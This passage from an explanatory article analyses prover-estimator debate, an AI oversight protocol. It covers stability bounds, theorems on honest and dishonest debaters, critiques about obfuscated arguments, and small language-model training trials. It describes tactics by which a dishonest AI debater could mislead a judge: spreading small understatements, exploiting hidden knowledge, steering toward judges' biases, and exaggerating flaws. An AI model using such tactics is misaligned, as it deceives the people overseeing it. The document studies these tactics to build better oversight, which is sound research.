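The product is too high because it treats whether each of the ten ranges contains the factor as independent of the others. It gives a 35 per cent chance that all the ranges are empty, which both debaters know to be impossible. DF-QuAD does even worse, as it did with the reading programme's three required premises. With a base score of 0.5, its result is less than one part in a billion below 1. The correct answer, 0, is the lowest value that Adams's bound on accumulated doubts allows for ten steps at 0.9.

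The constellation approach gets the right answer if the modeller knows that exactly one subclaim is false and enters the probabilities accordingly, but it does not penalise a modeller who enters them carelessly. A forecasting system could penalise bad estimates once the outcome is known, but someone would then have to find out whether each scored claim is true. Prover-estimator debate replaces most of those checks with the threat of a bet.

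The threat works only against errors that Alice can see. If both debaters share a mistaken belief, neither has an incentive to expose it. If Alice knows more than Bob, she can exploit him. In the example, if Alice secretly knew the factor, she would choose the range that contains it, declare 0.9 too high and win 0.9 from Bob, even though he had done nothing wrong. A commenter raised this case when the protocol appeared. Irving answered that the two debaters must have similar abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model, and that Bob may need access to Alice's reasoning.

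Human bias is also a risk, because a person judges the last step. Another commenter imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could steer the debate towards such claims and gain at Bob's expense, whether he predicted the truth or predicted the judge's answers and so became inconsistent. Irving agreed that such systematic error is a big issue and that the protocol doesn't remove it.

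### How fast errors can grow

An honest Alice also needs protection. Suppose her claim is true and a dishonest Bob gives it a probability of 0.2. To stay consistent, he must also understate the probabilities of the subclaims so that together they imply 0.2. If he can do this by understating each one very slightly, Alice will find no large error to bet on in the next round.

ρ-stability limits how well this tactic can work. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and consider any joint distribution under which each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The way the claim depends on its subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution,

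P(the claim's answer is wrong) ≤ ρε

The distribution can link the subclaims in any way at all, and only their marginal probabilities matter.

ρ never has to exceed the number of subclaims. The union bound, which also underlies Adams's bound, limits the probability that the claim's answer is wrong to the sum of the q separate probabilities, which is at most qε.

A true claim that needs all q of its subclaims reaches this limit. Suppose Bob says there is a probability qε that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, and that otherwise all are true. By his account, each subclaim is false with probability ε, and the claim is false with probability qε. With ten subclaims, understating each subclaim's probability by 0.08 lowers the true claim's probability to 0.2.

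A majority vote is far more stable. Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 90 published papers support it, and 60 of them do. The outcome changes only if at least 15 of the 60, a quarter of them, are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected share of wrong papers is at most ε, so the probability that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4ε. Bob can reach this bound by declaring, with probability 4ε, that a randomly chosen quarter of the supporting papers is wrong, so ρ = 4. To bring the claim's probability down to 0.2, he has to misstate the probability of at least one paper by 0.2 or more, and Alice can bet on that paper.

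More generally, if a claim needs at least k of its subclaims to be true, and s ≥ k of them are, then ρ = s / (s − k + 1).

| How the claim depends on its subclaims | Correct answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must be true | all ten true | 10 |
| All ten must be true | exactly one false | 1 |
| One of ten is enough | all ten true | 1 |
| More than half of 90 must be true | 60 true | 4 |
| At least 50 of 99 must be true | exactly 50 true | 50 |

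The first two rows differ because a conjunction is easy to refute and hard to confirm. If a debater says that a claim fails because of one particular subclaim, the judge needs to check only that subclaim. The last row shows that a majority vote offers no protection when the majority is narrow.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the protocol as it stood before the correction. In that version, Bob gives the probability of each subclaim conditional on the answers to the earlier ones, and stability limits the effect of small errors in these conditional probabilities. This condition does not cover Bob's "exactly one is false" distribution, which gives the tenth subclaim a probability of 0 if the first nine are true. If all ten are in fact true, this conditional probability is as wrong as it could be, though every marginal is off by only 0.1. The older definition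 of stability also required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrink from subclaims to claim, whereas the new one allows them to grow and accounts for the growth.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The stake rises by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 when the human judges. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the initial reward is 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

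These stakes reward Alice for honesty. Let e₁ be Bob's error on the original claim, e₂ his largest error on its subclaims, and so on. If Alice always bets in the right direction and chooses the subclaim with the largest error, her average gain in round j is at least (eⱼ − ρeⱼ₊₁) times the stake. The next stake is ρ times as large, so the amount Bob saves in one round by passing his error down is exactly the amount at risk in the next. When we add up the gains, everything cancels except e₁/ρ^d. Bob's lie reduces Alice's initial reward by only e₁/ρ^(d+1), so on balance he loses by lying whenever ρ is above 1.

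Completeness, the first half of the main theorem, follows from this. If an honest Alice knows a ρ-stable way to split the claim at every level and can answer every subclaim correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If each of these two conditions can fail on a share γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ.

The second half, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For every strategy of hers and every margin η above 0, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below

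(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

This holds even if her splits are unstable and her subclaims are obfuscated. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right on 80 per cent of questions earns at most 0.8/256 plus η. Training can distinguish the two only if η is smaller than 0.2/256.

The cost of soundness falls on Bob. The proof bounds the size of his computation by a constant times

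q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and each step may consult Alice's own strategy. For a margin of 0.2/256, the factor 1/η² is about 1.6 million. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. It is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. For the 90 papers it is around 10⁸¹, so the example that shows stability at its best lies far outside the range where this bound means anything in practice. A cleverer Bob might need much less, since the bound is only an upper limit. But the protocol as analysed suits claims that split into a handful of parts.

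The proof also doesn't provide a Bob that anyone could run. It starts from an estimator that assigns equal probability to all combinations. Whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish its probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them toward the truth, and it shows that few adjustments are enough. Each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has. The theorem therefore establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find one without those answers. Because Bob's strategy is a response to a particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice.

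In return, training needs far fewer debates. If Bob has to guess where the flaw is, he catches it in about one debate in q^d, while the reward gap in prover-estimator debate is on the order of 1/ρ^d. With three levels of ten subclaims and ρ = 4, that means roughly 64 debates instead of 1,000.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so if Alice offers an unstable argument, she can fail to be useful without becoming dangerous. In code review, for example, a model might submit one giant function that is probably full of bugs. A reviewer can give the code a low probability of being correct without finding any of the bugs, and the model then has to provide enough tests that its case holds even if a few are worthless. The exception is when a debater makes an argument stable by replacing each subclaim with a vote among many pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on those pieces being independent,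 which the protocol doesn't check.

### Honest arguments that are delicate

In a comment on the forum post, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but thought it should change few minds about obfuscated arguments. The problem Barnes posed in 2020 was how to tell honest but delicate arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated will not accept a bad one, but will also reject many good ones. According to Barnes, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, and its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

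That last point holds for the 2025 definition, which kept ρ below 1. The 2026 definition admits a true conjunction with ρ = q, but the number of debates then grows as q^d, just as it does when Bob guesses at random, so admitting such an argument in principle has no practical benefit.

Suppose an honest Alice defends a theorem through three levels of ten lemmas each, all of them true and necessary. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as in the factoring case, starting from 0 for the theorem and reaching 0.999 for each of the 1,000 final steps. Whichever step Alice chooses, the human confirms it, and she gains 0.001. A dishonest Alice with one false step among the 1,000 also gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Her average gain is zero, compared with 0.001 for the honest Alice, but a single debate will almost never reveal the difference.

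Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and replied that the plan was to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes thought that the honest debaters of 2020 might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence, but also that counterexamples are easy to find. For example, when a model has learned to translate without labelled examples, there may be no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow. Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters can quickly tell which branch contains a flaw, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma.

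*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this protocol, Bob states no probabilities of truth. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob computes ρ for her answers, and Alice loses at once if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with weights that depend only on how the claim follows from its subclaims. The debate then continues on that subclaim, and so on until a human judges the last one.

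If 60 of 90 papers are said to support a claim, Bob picks one of those 60 at random. If the claim is false, at least 15 of the 60 don't support it, so his chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/4. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round and at least 1/ρ^d over a debate of d rounds. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, 191 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim with 95 per cent probability, while the full tree has 729,000 final steps. Bob doesn't have to judge any of the papers himself or assign probabilities to the 2^90 possible combinations of answers.

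This protocol also improves on its predecessor because its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas an estimator in the older protocol has to adapt to the particular Alice it faces.

It handles delicate arguments no better. If the limit on ρ is 4, an Alice who truthfully says that ten necessary lemmas all hold loses immediately. Li and colleagues prove that better rules can't avoid this if the protocol can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts on particular questions. A checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever answer is correct, then needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d verdicts. For the theorem with 1,000 necessary steps, a checker with 95 per cent reliability needs verdicts on at least 900 of them. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using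 Bob's own ability to solve the problems that Alice can solve, which is close to what Barnes hoped for.

The limit is less severe than it sounds for debates about evidence, because a conclusion that fails if any one of a thousand uncertain judgements is wrong doesn't deserve much confidence, and a scientist would look for a sturdier argument. The limit matters more in mathematics and software, where long conjunctions are normal and each step can be close to certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for the rest.

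### Trials with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer is correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and further runs used 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks of the final claim.

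The estimator trained after every batch of debates to lower its Brier score on the judged subclaims, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Neither improved steadily. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 for the smallest model, and its Brier score kept fluctuating for all three models. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger provers' rewards hovered near zero.

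A printed debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to establish, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level even though it was given the passage. When subclaims don't bear on a claim, even a perfect estimate of their truth doesn't help in judging that claim.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't support that strong a conclusion, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The estimator gave either a separate probability for each subclaim or a single distribution across them, and Guan and Hou describe no reward for consistency between rounds. Without a full joint distribution, the estimator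 can't express "exactly one of these is false", and without a consistency reward it lacks the protocol's reason to do so. Guan and Hou trained it directly on the judge's labels, a sensible shortcut that creates a different incentive from the protocol's.

The trial also didn't test obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and no question had a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou acknowledge this and propose to train the estimator on clean subclaims, adding hidden flaws only once learning is stable. Their result shows that small models can't yet play the game well enough for its incentives to matter.

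No later trial of the full protocol seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) asks whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than seeing the answer alone or hearing a single adviser, and explicitly sets aside prover-estimator debate and obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues used a much stronger model, but their critic argues in prose against a whole solution and gives no probabilities. In the transcripts, the critic often used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. A critic who wins by persuading the judge has an incentive to exaggerate, but an estimator who called every subclaim almost certainly false would score badly against any prover who could pick a true one.

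A useful trial would therefore need models that can already split claims sensibly, and questions where the experimenters have hidden a single flaw that neither model can find. It should also include honest arguments with the same structure, because otherwise an estimator that gave every long argument a low probability would appear to work.
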